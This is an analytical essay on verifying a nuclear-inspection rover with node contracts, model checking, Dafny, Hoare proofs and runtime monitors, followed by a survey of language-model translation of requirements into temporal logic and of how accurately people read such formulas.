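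The assumption is reasonable if it means that the software stores the latest message from each node, but a stored message can go out of date. The team also applied the join rule to a different rover, whose battery monitor and two route planners all feed one interface. If a battery reading persists while a planner works out a long route, the interface may combine the new plan with an old reading.

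In the nuclear store, persistence also conflicts with Navigation's guarantee. The published ⇔ allows `at` to be true only while the command is a move, so this arrival report must become false as soon as the Agent orders an inspection. The join rule applies only if the report persists until that inspection returns a colour, but keeping it true that long breaks Navigation's guarantee.

### The property derived for the rover

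Navigation and the Radiation Sensor both feed the Agent, so the team used the join rule. The result is the system-level property:

((∃! x, y ∈ ℝ • position(x, y)) ∧ 0 ≤ r) ⇒ ◊ (the Agent's guarantee)

If the robot has exactly one estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the Agent's guarantee will eventually hold.

To apply the rule, the team had to show that the guarantees of Navigation and the Radiation Sensor together imply the Agent's assumption, which is only that the radiation status is red, orange or green. The variable's type allows no other values, so the assumption holds whatever the other nodes do, or, as Luckcuck and colleagues put it, "by virtue of our definition of radiationStatus".

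The check therefore doesn't test arrival. It would still succeed if Navigation's guarantee were TRUE, or if Navigation were the node that copies each move command into its arrival report. The Agent depends on the other two nodes in practice, but the derivation doesn't demonstrate that dependence, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Because the Agent's assumption is always true, its own contract already implies that its guarantee will eventually hold after any input, with no condition on position or radiation, which is stronger than the derived property.

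The check would be useful if the Agent's contract made a stronger assumption, such as that Navigation never reports two places at once. That assumption follows from the published version, which uses ⇔, but not from the version with ⇒, so the composition step would have detected the difference between the two readings of "if".

The derived property also doesn't guarantee the mission requirements. Suppose the rover has had only green readings and gets stuck behind a tank on its way to waypoint 5. Localisation outputs one position, Navigation correctly reports no arrival, and the Radiation Sensor has no inspection to carry out. Without an arrival, the Agent's guarantee, read as intended, doesn't require it to do anything. Every contract holds, but REQ4 is violated because the rover never finishes inspecting the waypoints and the mission never ends in failure due to radiation. The team explains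 in prose how the Agent's guarantees "support" REQ1–REQ4, but doesn't derive the requirements from them.

An earlier verification of the battery-powered rover started from the requirement that the rover never runs out of battery, and proved that the node contracts imply it. The new rules start from the contracts, and from these the team could derive only that the rover recharges fully when required. Luckcuck and colleagues consider starting from the contracts more flexible because it can reveal properties that nobody specified. It is less suited to checking whether the contracts are strong enough to imply a particular requirement.

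### From one rule to a property per waypoint

The Agent is a program in Gwendolen, a language for agents that choose actions based on their beliefs and goals. The team checked it with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker that runs on the agent program itself. AJPF checks properties written as LTL formulas about the agent's beliefs, goals and actions. Cardoso and colleagues noted in their Curiosity study that these formulas can't contain variables, so "for all i" must be written as a separate formula for each waypoint.

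The Agent's first guarantee covers moving on from an inspected waypoint with no dangerous radiation. For waypoint 4, with B for "the agent believes" and □ for "always", the AJPF version is:

□((B going(4) ∧ B move_succeeded ∧ ¬B danger_red ∧ ¬B danger_orange ∧ ¬B going(0)) ⇒ ◊ B going(5))

Here `move_succeeded` abbreviates a longer expression for the success code that the path planner returns. "At waypoint 4" has become "was going to 4 and the move succeeded". The command to move to waypoint 5 has become a belief, held at some later point, that the rover is going there.

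Luckcuck and colleagues deliberately omitted from the AJPF property the condition that the rover has inspected waypoint 4, to get "a more general property". Removing a condition does make an "if … then" formula stronger, but here the stronger formula conflicts with the contract. In the contract, the Agent decides whether to go on after the inspection, when it knows the colour, while the AJPF property checks for danger on arrival. If the first sign of red comes during the inspection, the property still requires the agent to head for waypoint 5 at some point, although it should return to the door and stay there. The team reports that the program satisfies the properties, so presumably the simulated inputs never included a first danger signal during the inspection.

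The team used this pattern for waypoints 0 to 11 and wrote a separate property for the return from waypoint 12. For waypoint 0, the condition requires the agent to both believe and not believe that it is going to waypoint 0. This can't happen, so the property is vacuously true and doesn't test whether the rover ever leaves the door.

### The missed waypoint

The second guarantee requires the Agent to order an inspection at any uninspected waypoint. The command is `inspect(i)` in the contract, where `i` is the waypoint's number, but just `inspect` in the Gwendolen program, because the rover takes its reading wherever it is. The team's first AJPF version of the guarantee followed the contract closely and ended in "eventually the agent performs `inspect`".

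Luckcuck and colleagues noticed that the program could satisfy this property and still miss a waypoint. If the rover arrives at waypoint 4 and drives on without inspecting it, the property for waypoint 4 becomes true as soon as the rover inspects waypoint 5. In a mission without dangerous radiation, a rover could drive past the first eleven waypoints, inspect only the twelfth, and satisfy all twelve properties.

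The error arose only because the translation both dropped the waypoint number from the contract and added "eventually" to its formula. If the translation had kept the number, an inspection of waypoint 5 would not have counted for waypoint 4. Without "eventually", the inspection would have had to happen while the rover was still at waypoint 4.

The team then verified a second version, in which the agent records a belief after each inspection and the new properties require it to eventually believe that it has inspected the waypoint. The team admits that this translates the contract less directly but believes that it will "better capture the intent behind the guarantee".

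The published formula, however, ends in "◊ B inspect", without a waypoint number. Read literally, it has the same flaw as the first version, because a belief recorded at waypoint 5 would satisfy the property for waypoint 4. The paper's explanation suggests that the belief is meant to include the number, so this may only be a slip. Even with the number, the property is about the agent's records, so a program that recorded an inspection of waypoint 4 without carrying one out would satisfy it.

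### A second Agent, in Dafny

An advantage of contracts is that engineers can replace a node with another that meets the same contract. To demonstrate this, the team wrote a second version of the Agent in Dafny, the programming language with a built-in verifier, and translated the three guarantees into conditions that must hold when the program finishes. Dafny proved all of them automatically, but they differ from the contract in several ways:

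- The contract concerns the Agent's current command. The Dafny program returns a list, and the conditions require only that the right command is somewhere in it. After a red reading, the list could contain several more inspections before the return to the door.
- The contract sends the rover from waypoint i to waypoint i + 1. The Dafny condition requires a move to some waypoint on the map, so a jump from 4 to 9 would satisfy it.
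- The Dafny conditions apply only if the rover's wheels are ready. If they aren't, the program must return an empty list. Cardoso and colleagues had proved a similar safety check for the Curiosity rover, which also covered its arm and mast.

The team had to add a clock to the Dafny program so the verifier could prove that its loop ends. The loop stops after ten passes, too few for twelve waypoints, so a full mission would take more than one call. The LTL properties, by contrast, don't require the agent program to end. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend choosing whichever language suits the developer's needs, but the two proofs are not interchangeable. Someone would also have to rewrite the Dafny program by hand as a ROS node before the rover could use it.

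### Proofs on paper

For the Radiation Sensor, the team used Hoare logic, a method for proving line by line what a program does. The notation {P} program {Q} means that if P is true before the program runs, Q is true when it finishes. The sensor program stores the radiation at waypoint i as `input`, then compares it with 120 and 250 to choose the colour.

The proof that a reading below 120 gives green starts with {radiation_at(i) < 120}. After the first line, `input` is below 120, so the program takes the green branch and outputs green. It cannot take the other branches because they require `input` to be at least 120. The proofs for orange and red follow the same pattern.

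The full proofs in the paper's appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20 instead of 120 and 250. They therefore apply to a different program, which would classify a reading of 100 as red when the contract requires green. The error is easy to fix, since the same steps work for any two thresholds in increasing order, but a proof checker run on the actual program would have rejected the wrong numbers.

Another change matters more for the inspection. The contract requires `inspected(i)` to become true, but the sensor program has no such variable, so the team proved that `input` equals `radiation_at(i)`, the radiation at waypoint i. This holds in the model because the first line reads the value at waypoint i by definition. The real sensor measures the radiation wherever the rover is, so the proof doesn't rule out a reading from the wrong place.

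For Localisation and Navigation there is no proof, only the code review and the simulated runs described earlier.

### The generated monitors

VANDA, the team's program for reading contracts, translates each guarantee into a monitoring formula, and a framework called ROSMonitoring builds a ROS node that checks messages against the formula. VANDA rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B". It accurately translates the guarantee about inspections as "the rover is not at waypoint i, or it has already inspected i, or the command is to inspect i".

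The monitor for moving on to the next waypoint is less accurate. It omits the condition that the rover has already inspected the current waypoint. It also uses a wildcard for the waypoint's number, so i + 1 no longer has to be the number after the current one. Suppose the rover is at waypoint 5, which it hasn't inspected, and the message still contains the green status from waypoint 4. This monitor requires a command to move, while the monitor for inspections requires a command to inspect. The message can hold only one command, so one of the two monitors must report a violation even though the rover is behaving correctly.

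The monitor for the return to the door may have a similar problem. In the contract, `wayP` is the whole map from coordinates to waypoint numbers, but each message contains only one entry, in a field called `wayPNow`. If that entry is the rover's current waypoint, as the name suggests, a correct retreat from waypoint 7 would set off the monitor, because the monitor requires the coordinates of waypoint 0 and the message contains those of waypoint 7.

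The team ran the monitors on this case. In 30 runs, the rover detected dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the door, and the monitors made a negligible difference to how long this took. The experiment compared only times, so it is evidence that the monitors add little delay, but not that their verdicts are correct. The delay also stays small only if the monitors just detect violations, because blocking bad messages would take longer.

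The meaning of a monitor's verdict is unclear in the paper. In the main text, "false" means that the monitor has found a violation, but a footnote states that monitors "return false when no violation is detected".

The monitors also need the Agent's beliefs about its location, which the rover doesn't normally publish, so the team had to add code that sends them out as messages.

VANDA translates guarantees but not assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that checking both would mostly duplicate work, because one node's assumption usually follows from another node's guarantee. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover assumptions about the environment, and that a monitor can't distinguish a node's own failure from bad input.

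This gap could be dangerous in the case of the Radiation Sensor. If a broken detector reads −5, the sensor program outputs green, because −5 is below 120. This doesn't violate the guarantee, and no monitor checks the assumption 0 ≤ r, so the rover carries on without an alarm. Cardoso and colleagues did monitor such assumptions in the Curiosity study, including that the radiation level is positive. Luckcuck and colleagues describe assumption monitors as a useful extension, and their method doesn't prevent them.

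### One guarantee in six versions

The Agent's third guarantee, about returning to the door, shows how these changes accumulate.

| Version | When it applies | What must follow | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| REQ3 | The radiation at a waypoint is too high | The robot abandons the mission and returns to the entry point | – |
| English in the contract | The robot inspects a waypoint and the radiation is dangerous, or no waypoints are left | The robot returns to the exit | Now covers the normal end of a mission |
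| First-order formula | The status is red or orange, or there is no waypoint i + 1 | The command is a move to waypoint 0 | "Dangerous" includes orange; no mention of inspecting; i can be any number |
| LTL, for AJPF | The agent believes there is red danger (a second property covers orange) | Eventually the agent believes it is going to waypoint 0 | A belief replaces the command; a separate property covers the end of the mission |
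| Dafny | The wheels are ready and the status is red or orange | The list of commands includes a move to waypoint 0 | Wheels added; end of the mission dropped; order of commands left open |
| Monitor | The status is anything but green | The command in the same message is a move to waypoint 0 | End of the mission dropped; unknown colours count as danger |

The first-order formula is accidentally the strictest, because nothing ties i to the rover's position. Setting i = 12 always satisfies the condition that there is no next waypoint, so the Agent would have to send the rover to the door at all times. The later versions avoid this only because they omit that part of the condition or move it to a separate property about waypoint 12.

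If the rover finishes at waypoint 12 with a green reading and parks there, it violates the contract's English text and the separate AJPF property, but the Dafny condition and the monitor in the table both allow it.

A different problem appears if the radiation at waypoint 3 is 130, an orange reading. REQ1 allows the rover to skip inspections only if the level is red, so it should carry on. But every version from the first-order formula onwards sends it back to the door with nine waypoints uninspected. The team may well have wanted this caution, but then REQ1 would need changing. Verifying the program against the contract could not reveal this mismatch with REQ1, because both treat orange as dangerous.

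All the formal versions also omit the requirement that the rover actually "returns". They require only a command or a belief about where the rover is going, so a rover that breaks down halfway to the door satisfies them.

### The contract as a guide

Luckcuck and colleagues don't claim that these translations are exact. They describe the link between a contract and the verification of its node as "*not* formal", and use the contract as a guide to what to check. They argue that a robot's nodes are too varied for one verification method. A planner may be suitable for proof, while a component based on machine learning will probably need testing. The people verifying a node are in the best position to choose the method, and they are responsible for making sure that their chosen language captures the contract correctly.

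The missed waypoint is a good argument for this freedom. The team departed from the closest translation because that translation didn't express the guarantee's purpose, whereas a tool that applied fixed rules would have produced it anyway. The monitors show that automation doesn't ensure accuracy either, since their formulas lack conditions that are in the contract.

But the composition rules combine the guarantees as written, so their conclusions apply to the rover only if each node satisfies exactly those guarantees. The paper states that verifying the nodes against their contracts "implies the system-level property holds", but the AJPF and Dafny results are about other formulas, and nobody has proved that these imply the Agent's guarantee. Without that proof, the derived property is plausible for the rover but unproven.

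The group has tried to quantify the confidence that a mixture of methods justifies. For an earlier planetary rover, Farrell and colleagues considered testing, simulation-based testing and formal methods for each of four nodes. They judged that 9 of the 12 combinations could be used, and gave the verification of the whole system a confidence score of 75%. The score depends only on which kinds of method can be used on each node, so it would be the same whether a test and a proof of a node checked the same property or different ones.

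## Translation by language models

People wrote the rover's contracts, and people or fixed rules produced every later version. A large language model can produce a formula directly from the English. It accepts any sentence, whereas FRET has the author fill in a template, which requires choosing a timing or a trigger. A language model's formula also fixes the timing and trigger, but the author may never learn that there were other options.

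### From a sentence to a formula

The usual pipeline took shape in 2023 with research systems such as nl2spec, NL2TL and Lang2LTL. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, define its four steps. Applied to the arrival requirement for waypoint 4, they would go like this:

1. Lifting: software finds the phrases that describe a state or event and puts placeholders in their place. The sentence becomes "If prop_1 and prop_2, then prop_3".
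2. Translation: a model turns the shortened sentence into a formula, such as G((prop_1 ∧ prop_2) → F prop_3).
3. Grounding: each placeholder gets a name from the robot's vocabulary, here `move_to_4`, `localised_at_4` and `concluded_at_4`.
4. Verification: a program checks the finished formula against traces, and a failure can send it back for repair.

Some systems merge the first two steps by asking a general-purpose model for both the propositions and the formula. A model can also write FRETish, from which FRET then generates the formula.

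Lifting can go wrong on the arrival sentence, even though it looks like the easy step. Localisation reports that the robot "is at (x, y)", and Navigation concludes that "it is at (x, y)". If the software treats the two phrases as one proposition, it produces G((prop_1 ∧ prop_2) → F prop_2). This formula is true of every trace, so no robot could violate it.

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports another problem with lifting. A chat model that rewrites a sentence with placeholders may also change the rest of the sentence. In the paper's example, GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually", which the next step needed. The paper's system, GraFT, uses a small model that only labels each word with a number, so it can't alter the sentence. During translation, GraFT blocks every symbol that the grammar of temporal logic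 doesn't allow next. This leaves between 1 and 20 options at each point in a formula, out of about 32,000 symbols in the model's vocabulary.

The output is then always a well-formed formula, but it may still be wrong. The paper translates the sample command "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as F(red_room ∧ F green_room). The formula turns "and" into "and then", which is probably right here. But if `green_room` refers to the robot's position, a robot that leaves the box behind satisfies the formula. The formula is correct only if `green_room` refers to the box's position, and a grammar cannot ensure that it does.

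### 450 formulas judged by hand

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six general-purpose models 15 requirements from seven software specifications to find out which mistakes the models make. The prompt contained two worked examples and asked for a formula with a short explanation. Each model attempted each requirement five times, in a fresh session each time, for a total of 450 formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa had written their own formula for each requirement as a guide, but they accepted any formula with the right meaning.

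| Model | First attempt correct | At least one of three | At least one of five | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 90% | 93% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% | 93% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 84% | 87% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 90% | 93% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 87% | 93% | 0.50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 81% | 87% | 0.43 |

The ranking matters little now, because all six models have since been superseded and the top two differed by only about one formula in 75. Four models each got at least one of their five attempts right for 14 of the 15 requirements, but someone has to pick out the correct formula from the five. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore regard success on the first attempt as the more relevant measure for industry.

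Each model produced five formulas for each requirement, and consistency is the proportion of pairs of those formulas that have the same structure. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different forms. A reviewer who sees five different formulas therefore can't conclude that four of them are wrong.

Newcomb and Ochoa also rated the requirements by difficulty in advance. Averaging their results within each rating gives an odd pattern:

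| Rated difficulty | Requirements | First attempt correct | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 4 | 64% | 83% |
| Hard | 5 | 75% | 90% |
| Very hard | 3 | 66% | 94% |

Two requirements explain why the medium requirements had the lowest success rate. One was rated medium and had a success rate of 17%, and the other was rated hard and had a rate of 27%. Together they accounted for about two fifths of all failures. Without them, the medium requirements would average 80% and the hard ones 87%.

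The medium requirement allows a manual override except during "EMCON" and "HERO" conditions, which are military restrictions on radio transmission. Let e and h stand for the two conditions, a for an active automatic mode and p for permission to override. GPT 5-mini wrote G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), which means that when the automatic mode is active and neither condition holds, the override is permitted in the next step. During EMCON the left-hand side is false, so a system that permits the override still satisfies the formula, and the exception has no effect. To forbid the override, p has to be on the left of the arrow, as in G(p → (¬e ∧ ¬h)).

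The same difference between "if" and "only if" caused trouble in the arrival requirement. The word "except" makes the intended direction clearer than the rover's "if … then" does, but the models still got it wrong in most of their combined attempts.

The requirement with the 27% success rate is about a conference call in which only the person who started it may talk and the others may only listen. Many formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. The models made no mistakes on another "hard" requirement, which is about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens. That requirement is longer, but its phrases correspond closely to "if" and "until". The models had more trouble with permissions and exceptions than with length.

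Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 137 errors in the roughly 115 incorrect formulas:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| An expected temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| A proposition is defined but never used | 12 |
| A proposition is written in the negative | 8 |
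| The formula adds an implication that the requirement doesn't contain | 7 |
| A logical or temporal operator is misused | 6 |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

A grammar like GraFT's would have prevented the rarest error in the table but few of the others. The most common error is a missing part. If that part was a restriction, the formula is easier to satisfy without it, and neither a proof nor a test will reveal the omission.

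The propositions account for 49 of the errors. Models often packed several conditions into one proposition, or created separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". A model checker treats these as unrelated, so it will include states in which the connection has both succeeded and failed. Other proposition errors are closer to matters of style. For example, a negatively worded proposition doesn't necessarily change a formula's meaning, but it still made the formula count as incorrect. The pass rates may therefore slightly understate how often the formulas had the right meaning.

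The permitted operators did not include "if and only if" (⇔), so Newcomb and Ochoa marked down the one formula that used it. Luckcuck and colleagues published the rover's arrival guarantee with ⇔, and a model that returned their version would have failed for the same reason.

### High scores without grounding

Some translators have scored close to 100% on published benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks supply the propositions or ignore them when scoring, so they test only whether the operators are right.

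VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English, Walker and colleagues, tests the other steps too. It covers a warehouse robot, a search-and-rescue robot and a system of traffic lights, each with a fixed list of the actions and objects that may appear in a formula. The warehouse sentences often use different names for objects from those in the list. For example, a `bench` is described as a "long chair" and a `wine_glass` as a "glass for alcoholic beverage".

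NL2TL translated 100% of the sentences correctly in all three settings when the benchmark supplied them with placeholders already in them. When NL2TL also had to do the lifting and grounding, it scored 60% for the traffic lights, 54% for search and rescue and 46% for the warehouse.

Even these lower scores may be too high. The best method for grounding warehouse sentences got every proposition in a sentence right only 13% of the time, so the share of entirely correct formulas can't have been 46%. The end-to-end scores are almost identical to those from another test in the paper, which checks whether a formula accepts one good trace and rejects one bad one. A wrong formula can pass that test. For example, if the robot must at every moment deliver the bench, wait, or look for the wine glass, a trace in which it only waits satisfies the formula whatever object the model has substituted for the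 wine glass.

A second system from the same group, described by English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, treats grounding as a series of multiple-choice questions. For "deliver it to shipping", a small model first picks an action from the robot's list, `deliver`. The list specifies that `deliver` needs an item and a location, so the model then chooses one of each, and can't choose a location where an item belongs. The paper scores several systems on VLTL-Bench with and without grounding:

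| System | Correct if grounding is ignored | Traffic lights, grounded | Search and rescue, grounded | Warehouse, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | 95–99% | 60% | 54% | 46% |
| Lang2LTL | 100% | 74% | 59% | 39% |
| GinSign | 100% | 98% | 93% | 95% |

GinSign nearly solves the benchmark, but the benchmark is small. Its sentences come from 43 templates, and each vocabulary has only 4 to 7 actions and 44 to 175 objects and places. When the team tested the model on a setting left out of its training data, it still chose the right object or place 94 to 97% of the time, but its F1 score, which balances false matches against missed ones, was only 61 to 73%.

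Grounding also involves more than choosing a name from a list. The rover's vocabulary contains both `position` and `at`, and "the Robot is at (x, y)" fits either. Even if a model correctly chooses `position` for Localisation's estimate, the formula still requires exact equality with the goal and has no symbol for the rover's physical location. These problems come from the vocabulary, so a translator that uses it perfectly will reproduce them.

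### What counts as a correct formula

A person can judge 450 formulas but not tens of thousands, so most benchmarks automatically compare each formula with a reference formula written or generated in advance. The results can vary greatly with the strictness of the comparison.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, provide a clear case. Their system translates requirements about numerical signals into signal temporal logic (STL). For a flight requirement with "half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots", the formula needs seconds, metres and metres per second:

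F[0,1800]((altitude > 3048.0) ∧ (speed ≥ 102.89))

A language model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, interprets the sentence and calls ordinary programs to convert the units and do the arithmetic. The team also trained the model to distinguish an event, such as a signal rising above a threshold, from a state, such as the signal being above the threshold. FRETish makes the same distinction with "upon" and "whenever".

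Ye and colleagues scored the formulas translated from English by comparing them part by part with the reference formulas. They accepted small numerical differences and any order of terms joined by "and". People then judged the meaning of the formulas in a random sample of 100 cases.

| Model | Correct by automatic matching | Correct by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
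| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored half as high as ReasonSTL under automatic matching, but human judges found the two equally accurate. ReasonSTL was trained on formulas in the benchmark's format, so its correct answers usually had the expected form, while Claude's correct answers often didn't.

A better automatic method is to test whether two temporal formulas are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. For example, G ¬collision and ¬F collision are equivalent. Programs can decide equivalence for linear temporal logic, so it no longer matters how an answer is written.

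Translation into first-order logic has had the same scoring problem, but worse. Two widely used benchmarks give conflicting results for GPT-4, with about 52% of its translations correct on FOLIO without worked examples and around 80% on MALLS. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* that neither figure can be trusted.

FOLIO checks whether the translated sentences of a short story correctly support, contradict or leave open a translated conclusion. A single bad sentence can make the result wrong, and the check does not distinguish this from ten bad sentences. MALLS compares the truth tables of the translation and a reference formula, ignoring what the quantifiers mean. A formula that has "there exists" where it needs "for all" can therefore still get full marks, while a correct translation that uses one predicate, `CountryInEU`, where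 the reference uses two gets only 7/8.

Some of the MALLS references are wrong as well. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", the instructions to the human checkers accept

∃x (Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))

This is true whenever the world contains something that is not a turtle, because the "if" part is false for that thing.

Brunello and colleagues separate the choice of vocabulary from the logic. They give the model a sentence and a list of predicates with their meanings, and an automated solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to the reference. To rule out memorised answers, they also ask the model to pick the right formula from a set in which each of the others differs from it by one edit, such as an added "not" or a changed quantifier. The chat models GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and two versions of Qwen3 performed strongly on these tests, although none was among the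 largest models even in 2025.

That is good evidence that models can handle the logic of a single sentence. Translating a requirements document is harder because the model has to define the predicates itself and use the same ones across all the sentences. Newcomb and Ochoa found that models tended to write propositions that were too specific to reuse in other requirements.

Scoring translations by equivalence to a reference also has a limit, because the score measures how often a model settles questions the English leaves open in the same way as whoever wrote the references. Suppose a benchmark included the arrival requirement, with the published guarantee as the reference. A model that translated "if … then" as ⇒ would be following the English, but the solver would mark it wrong because the reference has ⇔. If a temporal benchmark used the "eventually" version, G((c ∧ p) → F a), as its reference,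 a model that added a deadline and a memory of the command would fail, though its formula is probably closer to what the requirement's author meant.

### A translator for a mine rover

The newest models do very well when commands are short and the vocabulary is fixed. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra alongside their own much smaller translator, which is meant to run on the robot. One of their three tests involves a rover that inspects an underground mine and places explosive charges.

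Their translator is a classifier with 421 million parameters. Instead of generating text, it answers a fixed list of questions about a command, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and, if so, which one. It answers all the questions in one pass. A simple program then puts the answers into formula templates, many of them based on the mission patterns of Menghi and colleagues, and joins the results with "and", so the final formula is always well-formed.

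The template for blasting shows how much a template can settle in advance. If the rover has 60 seconds to get clear, part of the formula is

G(explosive → (¬deadline_60 U ¬blast_zone))

The formula requires that, once the rover has placed a charge, the deadline must not pass until the rover is outside the blast zone. A clock outside the formula has to make `deadline_60` true at the right moment. The "until" is strong, so the rover must also leave the zone. An operator who types "get out within 60 seconds" never sees these decisions, which an expert has made carefully, once for all such commands.

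For commands that no list of templates covers, the team made a second version that builds the formula from the outside in. Given the instruction that whenever the robot is at street 5, it must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4, the classifier first chooses "always", then "if … then", then `street_5` and "until", and continues until the formula has no gaps.

All scores below measure equivalence to a reference formula. The comparison model is Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the best of the small language models the team fine-tuned for each test.

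| Test | Schön and colleagues' translator | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine rover, 599 commands | 95.4% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Robot with many numbered places and objects, 678 instructions | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Nested formulas of unfamiliar shapes, 1,992 sentences | 66.3% | 52.2% | 74.0% | 73.3% |

The translator took 1.3 seconds to translate a mine command on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, which makes it practical where there is no network. It took about 7.5 seconds for each of the nested formulas.

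The large models chose the right propositions from the mine rover's 36 in nearly every command, so the poor grounding scores of earlier models on VLTL-Bench are no longer good evidence of what is possible. Nesting is still difficult, and both large models missed about a quarter of the third test, in which one temporal condition sits inside another. Some of these misses may not be misreadings, because a nested English sentence can often be reasonably translated into more than one formula. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-6 Astra was on a low reasoning setting, so it may be capable of more.

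The mine commands are also tidier than a real operator's would be. Schön and colleagues generated them from their own templates and then had a language model rephrase them. The team notes the shortage of instructions written by people.

The list of questions limits what the fast version can express. A translator that joins its templates with "and" can't produce the "or" that the nuclear-store mission needs unless a template already contains it. Given that mission, it would output a well-formed but wrong formula.

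### Asking the author

When a sentence has two reasonable meanings, a more capable model can only make a better guess at the intended one. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks for clarification instead. It goes through two stages before writing an STL formula.

In the first stage, a fine-tuned language model checks for missing information about time, numbers or conditions. If any is missing, a second model generates a question for the user, and the system adds the answer to the requirement and checks again. In the second stage, another detector checks for ambiguity, either in what a word such as "it" refers to or in the meaning of the whole sentence. To determine what to ask the user, the system generates several formulas for the same sentence, translates each back into English and compares the translations for differences.

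Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a requirement that between seconds 10 and 150, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, signal x₂ "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". The system asks for the size of the decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

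The formula preserves neither answer. Its 30 seconds begin at time 0, so if x₁ crosses the threshold at second 100, the restriction on x₂ ended 70 seconds earlier. To start the 30 seconds at the crossing, the second operator must be inside the first, as in G[10,150]((x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)), although this version restarts the 30 seconds at every moment when x₁ is above 0.2. The formula also changes "decrease 0.5" to "below 0.5", so a signal that falls from 3 to 2.5 violates it. The question hadn't made clear whether the user should give the size of the decrease or the value x₂ should fall to. A good dialogue can therefore still produce a bad formula, so the user needs a way to check the formula as well as the questions.

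On average the system did much better than in this example. Ten graduate students and researchers with experience of STL answered its questions about flawed requirements from two public datasets. Human evaluators judged 92% to 98% of the resulting formulas correct, depending on the dataset and the type of flaw. General-purpose models that asked their own questions reached 58% to 82%, and Claude 4 Sonnet was usually the best of them. The detectors were right about 90% of the time, while three computer science students doing the same job were right roughly 80% of the time for vagueness and 72% for ambiguity.

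The results may be weaker in practice for two reasons. Fang and colleagues trained the detectors on clean requirements that they had spoiled using GPT-4o, for instance by replacing "exceeds 50" with "is high", and engineers may leave gaps of other kinds. The participants also hadn't written the requirements themselves, and a real author might not know the answer or might need to ask a colleague. The dialogues averaged 3.7 rounds per requirement on one of the datasets. At that rate, a document with 146 requirements, like the dressing robot's, would take about 540 rounds.

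For the arrival requirement, ClarifySTL would probably ask how soon Navigation has to reach its conclusion, because the sentence gives no time. It is less likely to ask how close the robot has to be to (x, y), because a pair of coordinates looks like complete numerical information. Whether it would ask about "if" depends on the formulas it generates for comparison. If they all contain ⇒, it would see no difference to ask about, and the requirement's author would not learn that ⇔ was an option.

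## How accurately people read and write the formulas

The usual safeguard against a wrong formula, whether a person or a program wrote it, is for an engineer to read it and decide whether it matches the requirement. This works only if engineers read formulas accurately, which researchers have often assumed. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25 that claimed people could understand the formulas. Three cited research on people to support the claim, but none reported an experiment in which anyone besides the authors had to interpret a formula.

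### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then tested the claim on 62 adults. They recruited volunteers from the general public and also wrote to research groups in formal methods. The participants saw a game on a grid, in which a blue team must reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who stand still. Each case consisted of a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited what blue could do. The participant had to choose one of three answers:

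- The specification is valid, because blue wins under every plan it allows.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because it allows a plan under which blue loses.

As a simplified example, suppose a specification requires only that blue reach the flag within 20 steps and never meet a red player. Blue would satisfy it without winning if it reached the flag and stayed there, so the specification is invalid. To see this, the participant has to look for a plan that satisfies the formula without winning.

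After instruction and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a pool of 60. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who approved every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%.

The participants leaned towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In a safety review this is the worst kind of error, because it means approving specifications that permit an accident.

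Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher (the rank correlation was 0.28), but scores varied widely even among the 13 who counted as familiar. These 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, which makes an expert's confidence poor evidence that a formula is right. The other participants were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful.

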